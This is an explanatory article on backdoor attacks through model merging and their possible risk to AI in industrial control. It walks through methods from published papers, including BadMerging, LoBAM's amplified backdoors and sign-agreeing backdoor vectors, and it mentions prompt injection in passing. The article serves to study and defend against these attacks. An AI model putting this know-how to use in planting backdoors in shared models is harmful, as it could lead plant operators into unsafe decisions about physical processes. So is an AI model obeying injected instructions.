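# Model merge attacks on AI used in industrial control

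## What are model merging and a merge attack?

Model merging combines the weights of several separately trained neural networks into a single network, usually without further training. It takes little compute, and it lets a team assemble a model with several skills from models that other people have trained and published. In a merge attack, someone supplies one or more models prepared so that the merged model behaves as the supplier wants. If the merged model then advises plant operators or writes control logic, the hidden behaviour could lead it to make an unsafe recommendation about a physical process.

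Researchers have demonstrated merge attacks on image classifiers and general language models, but there seems to be no published demonstration on an industrial control model. The threat to industrial plants is therefore an inference, though the arithmetic of merging is the same whatever the model is for.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples.

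Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most take a base model, which a developer has already trained on broad data, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples from their field. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that the weight changes in most of the language models it examined stayed within about 0.002.

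A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. It is a list with one number per weight, recording how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved that weight. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) showed that adding or subtracting a task vector can change a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. Adding the same vector to the original model gives back the toxic model. A task vector can therefore hold unwanted behaviour as readily as a skill, and merge attacks depend on this.

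A full task vector is as large as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), found a way to make it much smaller. They freeze each base weight matrix W₀ and learn only a correction to it, which they force to be the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method shrank the file for each new task, called a LoRA adapter, from 350 GB to 35 MB. Multiplying B by A gives the full change to the matrix, so an adapter is in effect a compressed task vector. Hu and colleagues also note that if BA is added into W₀ before deployment, the model runs as fast as the original. Engineers often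 call this step "merging" too, although it may involve only one adapter. Afterwards, the adapter is no longer a separate part of the running model.

### Why merged models need a common base

Merging adds weights position by position, so the networks need the same architecture, with the same layers, of the same sizes, in the same order. A shared architecture is far from enough to make a merge work.

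Each unit in a layer of a network computes some feature of the input. Swapping two units in a layer, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, does not change the function the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of such rearrangements for ResNet50, a common image classifier, at about 10 to the power 55,109. Two teams that train the same architecture from different random starting points will almost certainly end up with different arrangements. Unit 17 in one network then computes a different feature from unit 17 in the other, so averaging the networks' weights blends unrelated features. Fine-tuned copies of one base model avoid this problem because they keep its arrangement of units.

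There is also a geometric way to put it. The loss of a model is a number that measures how badly it performs on some data, and one can picture the loss as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to sit in the same basin, so the straight line between two of them crosses no high ridge, and the midpoint of that line (their average) still works. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, state a bound for the average of two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

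loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss landscape can change, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The right-hand side is small for copies of the same base model because their weights are close together. The guarantee covers only the data used to measure the loss, so it does not cover a backdoor that those data never trigger.

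Computing a model's changes against the wrong base can ruin the result, even when the wrong base is closely related to the right one. Yu and colleagues took WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model fine-tuned from CodeLlama-13b-Python. Code Llama is Llama 2 with a further 500 billion tokens of code-related training. They computed the model's changes against plain Llama-2-13b instead of its true base, then deleted a random tenth of those changes. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, dropped from 63.41 to zero. The changes were usually within 0.0002 when computed against the true base, but often exceeded 0.01 when computed against Llama-2-13b. The test involved no second model, so it was not a failed merge, but it isolates the cause of the failure, which is that the computed changes contained a great deal of essential knowledge when they should have been only a small correction. Both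 bases belong to the same family and have the same nominal size, so a person checking only those two facts would not have noticed the error.

Networks trained separately can sometimes be merged. Ainsworth and colleagues reorder the units of one network to match the other before averaging their weights. They merged two independently trained ResNet classifiers this way, on a small image dataset, with no rise in loss along the straight line between the networks' weights after reordering. But the main published merge attacks still assume that the models share a common base, as does everyday merging of language models.

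### The merging formula

Write θ for a model's complete list of weights, τ for a task vector, and λ for a merging coefficient, the number by which a task vector is multiplied before it joins the base. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, a paper on attacks against merged language models, use the standard form (in slightly different symbols):

θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

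Suppose a toy model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0). One contributor fine-tunes it to (1.4, 2.0) and another to (1.0, 1.5), so their task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.5). With a coefficient of 0.3 for both, the first weight becomes 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.12 and the second becomes 2.0 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.85. The merged model, (1.12, 1.85), has 30% of each contributor's change.

A coefficient of 1 would give (1.4, 1.5) and preserve both changes, because the two contributors never touched the same weight. Real task vectors overlap. If the second contributor had also lowered the first weight from 1.0 to 0.7, the changes of +0.4 and −0.3 would nearly cancel. A coefficient of 0.3 would then give a first weight of 1.03, which keeps little of either change. This is called interference, the loss of learned behaviour when task vectors change the same weights in conflicting ways. It happens even without an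 attacker, and most of the variety among merging methods comes from attempts to reduce it.

**Simple averaging** gives each of the n models a coefficient of 1/n. In the original toy example, the result is (1.2, 1.75). Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged models trained on the same task with different settings. They got their best result by adding models one at a time and keeping each only if accuracy on held-out data did not fall. A large image classifier built this way scored 90.94% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 90.78% for the best single model.

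In **task arithmetic**, whoever merges the models chooses the coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing on held-out data. Their merges of two image classifiers kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and their merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Many later users skip this testing and set the coefficient to 0.3. With eight contributors, that gives each one 2.4 times the weight it would have in a simple average.

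**TIES** is designed to reduce interference, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) traced in *TIES-Merging* to two causes: small, unimportant changes in one model that dilute an important change in another, and changes that pull the same weight in opposite directions. The method first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest entries (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total change. Finally, it averages only the entries that match the chosen sign, scales the result and adds it to the base. In the conflicting toy case, ignoring trimming, +0.4 outweighs −0.3, so TIES discards the −0.3 and keeps the 0.4 at full size.

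**DARE** (drop and rescale), from Yu and colleagues, sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps each entry's expected value the same. With p = 0.9, for example, the remaining entries are multiplied by ten. Yu and colleagues could set 90% of the entries to zero in their models, and 99% in the largest ones, with little effect on performance. DARE needs a separate method to combine the task vectors. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), in which a language model developer describes its own merging code, pairs DARE with both task arithmetic and the sign election from TIES.

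Merging may work less well on models downloaded from the public internet than the original papers suggest. Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language model development, and MergeKit, an open-source toolkit, lets people with little expertise do it. But in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tried six methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, each with twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably beat the base model, and the gain was generally under 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model's score. Hitit and colleagues ran TIES with a coefficient of 0.1 and task arithmetic with 1.0, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, a plant team that merges strangers' models to get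 a better general model takes on a supply-chain risk for what may be a very small improvement.

Settings also vary widely between users. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.3 for task arithmetic and a drop rate of 0.9 for DARE, whereas *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) uses a coefficient of 1.0 and a drop rate of 0.2. Some methods choose a separate coefficient for every layer. A contributor therefore cannot know how strongly a contribution will count in the merged model, and this uncertainty is the main technical obstacle for an attacker.

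### Backdoors and the threat model

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a certain word in a text. The model otherwise behaves normally. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), the first backdoor attack designed for merging, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that classifies speed-limit signs correctly unless the picture contains the trigger, in which case it classifies them as stop signs.

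The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attack inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If researchers feed a model 200 inputs with the trigger and it gives the attacker's chosen answer on 180, the rate is 90%. The rate means little without the model's performance on clean inputs, since a model that always gave the attacker's answer would score 100% but be easy to detect. Rates from different experiments are also hard to compare. Success for an image classifier is one wrong label out of a fixed set, while for a language model it may be a whole harmful passage, and someone has to decide what counts as harmful.

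A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and what the defender can see. The threat model in *BadMerging*, by Zhang and colleagues, includes two ways for a malicious model to enter a merge. In the first, the attacker publishes a model on an open platform, advertises good results, and waits for someone to download and merge it. In the second, several companies agree to build a merged model together, each training on its own private data, and one of them contributes a malicious model. The second is perhaps more natural for industry, where firms may be willing to share a model but not their process data. The first is also plausible. To improve their text classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and found 427 compatible candidates. They tried the task vector of each and kept whichever did best on held-out data. To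 be chosen this way, an attacker's model has to be useful as well as malicious.

The attacker controls the contributed model's training data, training process, final weights and published description. In the setting of *RogueMerge*, the attacker controls nothing else and does not know which algorithm and coefficients the person merging will choose, how many other models will go into the merge, or whose they are. The attacker does need to know the base model, which is not secret if it is openly published. Most published attacks use a single malicious contributed model, but *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger and spreads its effect over two contributed models.

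In theory, the person merging the models is well placed to detect an attack. *RogueMerge*, by Zhang and colleagues, assumes a defender who can examine every submitted task vector and the merged model in full, and can run any test on them before deployment. But this person normally lacks the contributor's training data and any record of the training. Reading a few billion parameters is also far from enough to show what they do. Ordinary acceptance tests measure performance on ordinary inputs, where a backdoored model is designed to behave well.

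Researchers testing a backdoor in the laboratory put the trigger into the input themselves, so they give little attention to how an attacker would deliver it. Someone attacking a working plant would also have to get the trigger into the text, images or data the model receives, and how hard that is depends on the installation.

### Poisoned data and prompt injection

A merge attack is easy to confuse with data poisoning, which is better known. In data poisoning, the attacker slips corrupted examples into the victim's training data, and the victim's own training run builds the fault into the model's weights. In a merge attack, the victim may not train anything. The fault is already in weights supplied by someone else, and it has to survive scaling, addition and perhaps trimming before it reaches the deployed model. Many older backdoors do not survive this process. An attacker may also use both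 methods, poisoning their own training data to produce the malicious weights. Even then, screening the victim's training data does nothing against the merge attack, because the corrupted examples never left the attacker's computer.

In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it is running, such as a document or a message, and the model follows them instead of its proper instructions. This doesn't change the weights, so removing the text ends the attack, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights until somebody alters or replaces them. A merge attack can also make prompt injection easier. *RogueMerge* includes merge attacks meant to make the merged model more obedient to injected instructions.

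### The control loop

A heated tank illustrates the basic terms of industrial control. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller, often a program running on a PLC (programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment), compares the reading with the setpoint, or target temperature. It then adjusts an actuator, here the valve that lets in steam. The temperature changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. An operator watches from a control room, changes setpoints when production requires it, and can usually take over by hand. Interlocks and safety instrumented systems protect the process without relying on anyone's judgement at the time. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or stops equipment when a stated condition holds; it might keep the steam valve shut whenever the tank is nearly empty. A safety instrumented system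 has its own sensors, logic and actuators, separate from normal control, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. An advisory model, which is separate from the control loop and these protections, might recommend a new setpoint for the tank, and the operator or engineer decides whether to enter it.

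## Where do AI models, and merged ones, enter industrial control?

AI models do, or might do, several jobs in a plant. Some answer an engineer's questions without changing any control signal, some recommend setpoints, and some set equipment such as a heater by themselves. The more directly a model controls the equipment, the fewer people and the less fixed logic there are between a bad output and a physical effect.

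### Answering questions and diagnosing faults

Assistants that handle documents and answer questions are the furthest from the equipment. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) calls this the indirect use of language models in control engineering. Its examples include summarising literature and turning raw experimental logs into reports. Automation companies already sell similar assistants. The Siemens Industrial Copilot, Beckhoff's TwinCAT CoAgent and B&R's Automation Studio Copilot explain control code to engineers in a chat window. Explaining code is a narrower job than guiding an operator through a procedure, but these products also write new code, which brings them closer to the equipment.

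A fault-diagnosis model uses sensor signals, often vibration, to identify the likely defect in a machine. *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) is a laboratory study of bearings, the parts that support a rotating shaft. Its model had an average F1 score above 0.97 on each of four datasets. (F1 combines the share of reported faults that are real with the share of real faults found, and a perfect score is 1.) One stage of training fine-tunes ChatGLM-6B, a language model with 6.2 billion weights, through a LoRA adapter with only about 6 million trainable weights. One site could easily send an adapter that small to another. If the model raises a false alarm, a technician will probably inspect the machine before acting on it, but a missed fault prompts no inspection.

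### Recommending setpoints

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of research designs, describe how a language model might safely adjust a running process. The model acts as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes it chooses targets and limits, and a conventional controller with proven behaviour does the fast work in between. In simplified notation, the controller's output u depends on the measured state of the plant x and on the model's latest choice p:

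u = κ(x, p)

The controller keeps using p until the model supplies a new value. If the model's choice differs from the ideal one by δ, and the controller responds smoothly to changes in p, then the controller's output is wrong by at most L × ‖δ‖, where L is a fixed number that measures how strongly the controller responds. Small mistakes by the model then act like small disturbances, which control engineers know how to handle.

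Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and they name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. They also assume a limit on the probability of a large error. This assumption is reasonable for accidental mistakes but not for a backdoor, which produces an error of the attacker's chosen size whenever the trigger appears.

### Writing control logic

The best-documented industrial system writes control logic. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) set out to automate much of the programming of a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers that can serve hundreds of thousands of sensors and actuators. The whole team works for ABB, a leading DCS supplier.

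The programming starts from a control narrative, a prose document usually written by an outside engineering contractor. It can run from five to more than 500 pages, and might state, for example, that acid may flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full. A control engineer turns the narrative into a function block diagram, a drawing in which lines carry signals between ready-made blocks for sensors, valves and controllers.

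Spec2Control splits the narrative into sections and works through them with a series of prompts to GPT-5. The first prompts identify the types of block a section needs and its control strategy, such as keeping two inflows at a fixed ratio. Later prompts create and connect the blocks, fill in setpoints and alarm limits, and add interlocks. A last prompt checks that the result is complete, and conventional software then draws the diagram. A control engineer supervises the process, and reviews and tests the logic before loading it onto a controller.

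ABB's customers keep their narratives confidential, so Koziolek and colleagues had a language model write ten new ones, for plants including a refinery, a steelworks and a wastewater works. Experienced control engineers checked the narratives. Each of their 65 sections served as a test case, with a reference diagram that experts reviewed. GPT-5 identified the right control strategy in every case. It also got 98.6% of the control-strategy connections and 168 of 173 alarm parameters right.

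The 98.6% counts only the connections that belong to the main control strategy. Koziolek and colleagues did not score the "glue logic" that interlocks depend on (the ANDs, ORs and timers between blocks), because there are many valid ways to wire it. Their test library had only 13 fairly simple blocks, which led the model to improvise some safety features and omit others. They also did not test the diagrams against a simulated plant, which industrial practice requires before deployment.

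The claimed saving of 94–96% of human labour also leaves out the time an engineer needs to check that the logic matches the narrative. It compares five minutes of correcting the generated diagram with an estimated 86 to 128 minutes of drawing it by hand. The median time for the check was about 43 minutes per section, with or without the tool. Adding this to both sides reduces the saving to between 63% and 72%, which is still large. Most of the remaining human work is then review, during which engineers would also have to catch any malicious change.

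ABB has tried Spec2Control on commercial projects, including a desalination plant and an asphalt works, and a software team is turning it into a commercial tool. The prototype uses a hosted GPT-5 and merges no weights. (Koziolek and colleagues use "merging" to mean joining new control logic to existing logic.) But users can substitute another model, and a company that wants to keep its documents in-house might well choose an openly published one. Koziolek and colleagues cite several groups that have fine-tuned language models to write PLC code, and a merge would combine models of this kind.

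A model's distance from the equipment is an imperfect guide to how much danger it poses. A language model that writes control logic finishes its work before the logic runs, but a controller typically executes that logic every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a fault that gets through review and testing keeps running until somebody finds it.

### Acting in the loop

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, let GPT-4o operate the heater and fan of a small but real greenhouse, 60 cm high with a 100-watt heater. The prompt gave the target, current and outside temperatures, and GPT-4o returned a heater level, a fan setting and a short explanation. Some versions could also consult records of earlier runs or test an action on a predictive model. Every version followed the target temperature, although in one case a database lookup failed and GPT-4o made up an action anyway.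 This was a laboratory study of a slow process that tolerates errors, which is the easiest kind for a language model to control.

Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), reports prototypes for factory production. The language model plans production steps and issues commands through a digital twin, software that mirrors the physical system's state and offers functions for operating it. Xia found that humans still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

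### Are merged models used in plants?

There is no published sign that merged models are used in industrial control. Research preprints appear to contain no merged language model for industrial control and no merged fault-diagnosis model. Titles can mislead. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) is about fusing several kinds of information on a machine, which is different from merging weights. It is harder to tell whether anyone combines LoRA adapters in a plant, because an adapter added into the base weights is no longer a separate part. Companies also have little reason to publish how they built an internal model, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence that plants don't use merged models.

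*Merging Language and Domain Specific Models* (2025) gives a reason to merge models in specialised fields, where the labelled data needed for fine-tuning may be scarce. A plant operator in that position could, in principle, combine a good general assistant with a model that handles the vocabulary of its process. Song and Zheng list domain specialisation among the applications of merging, along with federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their data.

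Merging seems less promising for the small models that run on or near a machine. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026), the existing merging methods tested on a compact model for robots performed poorly. Different skills tend to use different weights in a very large model, but a compact model has less room, so separately trained tasks change many of the same weights and interfere once merged. So if plants start merging models, they will probably begin with language models that advise engineers or write code, not with small models inside a control loop.

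### Merging controllers in simulation

The closest research to a merged industrial controller comes from robotics. In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) trained Decision Transformers to move three simulated robots, called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. A Decision Transformer is a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of past states and actions and a target total reward.

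Merging complete transformers that had started from different random weights cut performance almost to zero. Merging only the attention layers, which relate one part of the input sequence to another, often did little harm. In one case, moving these layers from one robot's model to another's did not reduce performance. But some of the models performed just as well when their attention weights were replaced with random numbers, which means they had hardly been using attention. The successful swap is therefore weak evidence that merging preserves control skills.

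Another of their experiments was closer to ordinary merging. They trained one model on mediocre examples of all three tasks, fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on expert examples, and merged the three copies without further training. On the scale below, 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Model | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 72.0 | 39.9 | 74.9 |
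| Copy fine-tuned for that task | 108.3 | 70.5 | 108.8 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 60.2 | 43.7 | 70.4 |
| Merged by Fisher averaging | 84.3 | 45.5 | 99.0 |

Plain averaging produced a model that did worse than the starting model on two of the three tasks. Fisher averaging, which counts a model's weight more heavily the more that model's predictions depend on it, beat the starting model on all three but still fell short of the specialised copies. These losses occurred without an attacker, so a poor result from a merged controller does not prove sabotage. However, a team that expects some loss might overlook a malicious cause.

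*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses merging to avoid pooling the data from a fleet of robots, which can generate terabytes a day. Each robot uses its own data to train a policy, the network that turns observations into actions, and sends only that policy, whose weights take up megabytes. The method reorders the networks' units before averaging, as in *Git Re-Basin*. On 50 simulated manipulation tasks, the single merged policy performed about as well as one trained on all the data together.

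They also tested linear controllers, which are simple enough to show exactly how a merge can fail. Such a controller keeps an internal estimate s, updates it from each measurement y, and computes its output u from it:

s(new) = F × s(old) + G × y

u = H × s(new)

Reversing the signs of both G and H leaves the controller's output unchanged, because the first reversal flips the sign of the internal estimate and the second flips the output back. For example, a controller with G = 2 and H = 3 and another with G = −2 and H = −3 both turn a measurement of 1 into an output of 6, if the old estimate is ignored. Averaging them gives G = 0 and H = 0, a controller that always outputs zero. If the process is unstable without control, the merged controller cannot hold it steady, even though both originals worked.

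Reordering units cannot fix this example, because there is only one internal unit. Wang and colleagues got better results by searching over all invertible transformations of the internal estimate, including sign changes. Plain averaging sometimes worked well for controllers with no internal memory, which respond only to the current measurement and have no such hidden equivalents. Fine-tuning controllers from one base should also reduce the problem, since the copies would normally keep the same signs. But the example shows that testing two controllers separately does not establish that their average is safe.

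### Federated averaging

Federated averaging turns merging into a routine. A server sends the same model to every site, and each site trains it on local data and returns the new weights. The server averages them, sends the result out, and the cycle starts again. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated merging by plain averaging is exactly this procedure. With N sites, one round is:

θ(next) = θ(current) + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / N

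Here τ is a site's trained weights minus the weights it received at the start of the round. This is the usual merging formula with every coefficient set to 1/N, except that each merged model becomes the base for the next round. If four pumping stations receive a weight of 1.0 and return 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, they all start the next round from 1.05. According to *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), averaging was well established in federated learning before researchers extended it to merging separately fine-tuned models.

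Merging appeals to industry because a company can learn from all its sites without collecting their process data in one place. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the merged policy got worse only gradually as the robots merged less often, so the sites would not need constant contact. Wang and colleagues did not study process plants or robots that sent malicious weights.

A malicious site in a federated system receives the merged model after every round, so it can check the effect of its last contribution and try again. Someone who publishes a model for others to download gets one attempt and may never learn how the merge went. However, the malicious site's share of each merge is only 1/N, and honest sites keep training the model, which may gradually remove the unwanted change.

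### Where an outside contribution could enter

Public model hubs are the most open route into industrial control, because an attacker can publish a model there without any relationship with the plant whose engineers later download and merge it.

A contributed model could also arrive inside a vendor's product. The vendor might merge models from several sources before shipping, and the customer would see only the finished assistant. If the model is hosted, as in the Spec2Control prototype, the customer never holds the weights and can test only how the model behaves. The vendor or its supplier would have to inspect the contributed models.

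A third possible source is integrators, the companies that assemble and configure control systems for plant owners. An integrator might train an adapter on one customer's projects and merge it with others for the next customer, which would spread any bad adapter from plant to plant. Contractors also usually supply the control narratives that go straight into a tool like Spec2Control, so someone outside the plant may be able to influence what the model reads. An attacker who relies on a backdoor needs a way like this to deliver the trigger.

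The last route is a sister plant, another site of the same company with similar equipment. Its staff may have the most useful experience to share, and colleagues at other sites may accept its weights with few questions. But an intruder at the sister plant could alter the weights before the plant shares them.

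## How can one contributed model plant a backdoor in the merged model?

Merging usually scales down each contributed model, often with a coefficient as low as 0.3, so a backdoor that works perfectly in the contributed model may disappear from the merged one. Since 2024 researchers have studied which backdoors survive, first in image classifiers and then in language models. Each attack below needs only one malicious model, although an attacker can also split a harmful effect among several.

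### Dilution

Suppose a simple model gives each possible answer a score, and the scores depend linearly on the weights. A backdoor in the contributed model raises the score of the attacker's answer by 6 when the trigger is present, and a rise of 4 is enough to change the output. Merging with a coefficient of 0.3 reduces the rise to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the merged model still gives the correct answer. This weakening is called dilution. The backdoor would still work with a coefficient of 0.67 or more, but the attacker cannot rely on the coefficient being that high.

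Dilution also affects real networks, which are not linear. *BadMerging* (Zhang et al.) tested four older backdoor attacks on image classifiers by merging each backdoored model with five clean ones, using five merging algorithms. Before merging, the attacks succeeded on 89% to 100% of triggered images. The paper's introduction puts the success rate after merging at under 20%, but the detailed results include a rate of 28%, though most are below 10%. The success rate of BadNets, the simplest attack, fell from 100% to about 5% under task arithmetic.

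Nobody designed dilution as a defence. It is a side effect of the arithmetic, and it weakens useful skills as well as backdoors.

### Surviving an unknown coefficient

The classifiers in these experiments were versions of CLIP, a model that turns images and short texts into lists of numbers. To classify an image, it picks the class name whose list is most similar to the image's list. Contributors fine-tune only the part that handles images. Every class name therefore has the same list in every contributed model, and an attack succeeds if it makes the lists for triggered images similar enough to the list for the attacker's chosen name.

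Zhang and colleagues plotted how the positions of triggered images changed with the malicious model's coefficient. At 0, where the attacker contributed nothing, the images were scattered according to what they really showed. As the coefficient rose, each image moved steadily towards a cluster that the model assigned to the attacker's class, and at 1 the images had gathered there. With the older backdoors, a small coefficient did not move the images far enough to be assigned to that class.

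The toy model shows what a surviving backdoor needs. Let a be the rise in score that the trigger causes without any help from the attacker's model, and let b be the extra rise from the full malicious task vector. With a merging coefficient of λ:

total rise = a + λb

For the older backdoors, a is close to zero, so whether they work depends on λ. If a is 3 and b is 4, a λ of 0.3 gives 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2, which is enough for the backdoor to work. If a is 4 or more and b is not negative, the backdoor works at every λ.

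BadMerging acts on both terms, using a trigger that already pushes the base model towards the attacker's class and a malicious task vector that strengthens that push. In a real network, an image with the trigger can land in the attacker's class at coefficients of 0 and 1 but miss it in between, because class boundaries are curved. The attack therefore also optimizes for the attacker's class at intermediate points.

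The method needs both its special trigger and its malicious training to work reliably. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack under task arithmetic succeeded 18% of the time with the trigger but not the malicious training, 22% with the malicious training but without the special trigger, and 98% with both. The trigger alone did better under TIES, at 52%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to TIES leaving the merged model closer to the base model.

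The attacker does not know the other contributors' task vectors, so the method uses the base model as a stand-in for the rest of the merge. This works because task vectors for different tasks point in almost unrelated directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.042, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The other contributors' changes therefore do little to disturb the backdoor, for the same reason that merged skills interfere little with each other.

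With six contributors, the full attack succeeded on 97% to almost 100% of triggered images, across two datasets and five merging algorithms. In the case above, the merged model's accuracy on clean images was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a merge of clean models. The success rate fell only slowly as contributors were added, from 100% with two merged tasks to 92.5% with eight. On the largest image model tested, it was about 8 to 10 percentage points lower.

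### On-task and off-task attacks

A backdoor can corrupt the task that the attacker's own model was supplied to perform (an on-task attack) or a task that another contributor supplied (an off-task attack). The speed-limit sign misread as a stop sign could result from an off-task attack. The attacker might contribute only a classifier for everyday objects, which someone else merges with an honest contributor's traffic-sign classifier that the attacker has never had access to.

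Off-task attacks are possible because all contributors use the same fixed positions for class names. An attacker who knows that some model in the merge will recognise stop signs can aim for the position of "stop sign" without knowing the other signs in that task. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker nothing from the other contributor's task except the name of the target class and five example images of it. The attack succeeded 89% to almost 100% of the time across five target classes and five merging algorithms. It succeeded slightly less often when a task contained many similar classes, such as models of car.

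A plant engineer who receives a contributed model would naturally test it on the job it was supplied to do. An off-task backdoor could pass that test because it affects a different task. For example, an adapter offered for summarising alarm logs might, in principle, corrupt setpoint advice that the merged model learned from another contributor. This is an inference from image classifiers, in which the attacker can aim at a fixed class name, but free text has no such target.

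### Attacks through LoRA adapters

BadMerging assumes an attacker who can afford to fine-tune a whole model. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, asked what happens if the attacker can afford only a LoRA adapter. They repeated the BadMerging attack with adapters of different ranks:

| How the attacker fine-tuned | On-task success | Off-task success |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 98.6% | 98.3% |
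| LoRA, rank 16 | 58.6% | 41.9% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 57.3% | 35.3% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 46.8% | 30.4% |

Yin and colleagues suspect that adapters change the weights too little. In the on-task case, full fine-tuning moved the malicious model a distance of 129 from the base model, while the adapters moved it between 4 and 8, and dilution then made that small change even smaller.

The LoBAM attack makes up for this by amplifying the backdoor. The attacker compares a malicious version of the contributed model with a clean one, treats the difference as the backdoor, and enlarges only that difference. In the toy example, enlarging the rise from 6 to 14 leaves 4.2 after multiplying by the coefficient of 0.3, so the backdoor works again. Enlarging all the weights together gave poor results, probably because it doesn't single out the ones that matter to the attack. The attacker also can't enlarge the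 difference too much, because a model that differs greatly from a normal one is easier to detect.

Yin and colleagues tested LoBAM on a larger CLIP classifier, merging one malicious model with five benign ones for different tasks. The attacker had the same limited knowledge of the merge as in BadMerging. With CIFAR-100 as the attacker's task, LoBAM succeeded more than 98% of the time in both on-task and off-task attacks, while the next best method reached at most 57%.

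Industrial sites and integrators would probably exchange adapters, not full models. On this evidence, adapters are no safer than full models, despite being smaller. However, if an attacker doesn't design an adapter's backdoor to survive merging, the merge may well remove it.

### Backdoors as directions in weight space

LoBAM enlarges the difference between a malicious and a clean version of a model. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, study that difference directly. They define a backdoor vector as:

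backdoor vector = weights of the backdoored model − weights of the clean model

A backdoor vector is the list of weight changes found by subtracting a clean model's weights from those of a backdoored model fine-tuned for the same task. The subtraction removes most of what both models learned about the task and leaves roughly the backdoor. Like a task vector, a backdoor vector can be added to or subtracted from another model's weights. When Pawlak and colleagues added increasing amounts of one to a clean image classifier, attack success rose steeply while ordinary accuracy barely changed. Subtracting a backdoor vector weakens an attack, so it is a possible defence.

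Backdoors made separately had much in common. On three datasets, the vectors of different BadMerging attacks had cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.72, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for ordinary task vectors for the same task. Adding one attack's vector also strengthened another attack. The effect was strong when the attacks differed only in random seed or trigger position, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks.

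Pawlak and colleagues then tested backdoors under heavy dilution by merging ten models fine-tuned for the same task, only one of them malicious, with a coefficient of 0.1. BadMerging succeeded only 27% of the time on CIFAR-100, but 84% on ImageNet100, another image dataset. They built a stronger attack by combining several backdoor vectors and keeping only the entries that had the same sign in all of them. This raised success to 97% on CIFAR-100 and almost 100% on ImageNet100, with ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged. Keeping a random selection of entries instead gave 36% and 93%, so the agreement in sign mattered as well as the smaller number of entries.

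Even BadNets, which almost never survived this merge, rose to 12% on one dataset and 29% on the other, although the results varied widely between runs. If these results for image classifiers carry over to industrial control, a company that averages models from ten sites cannot rely on nine honest models to suppress a backdoor in the tenth.

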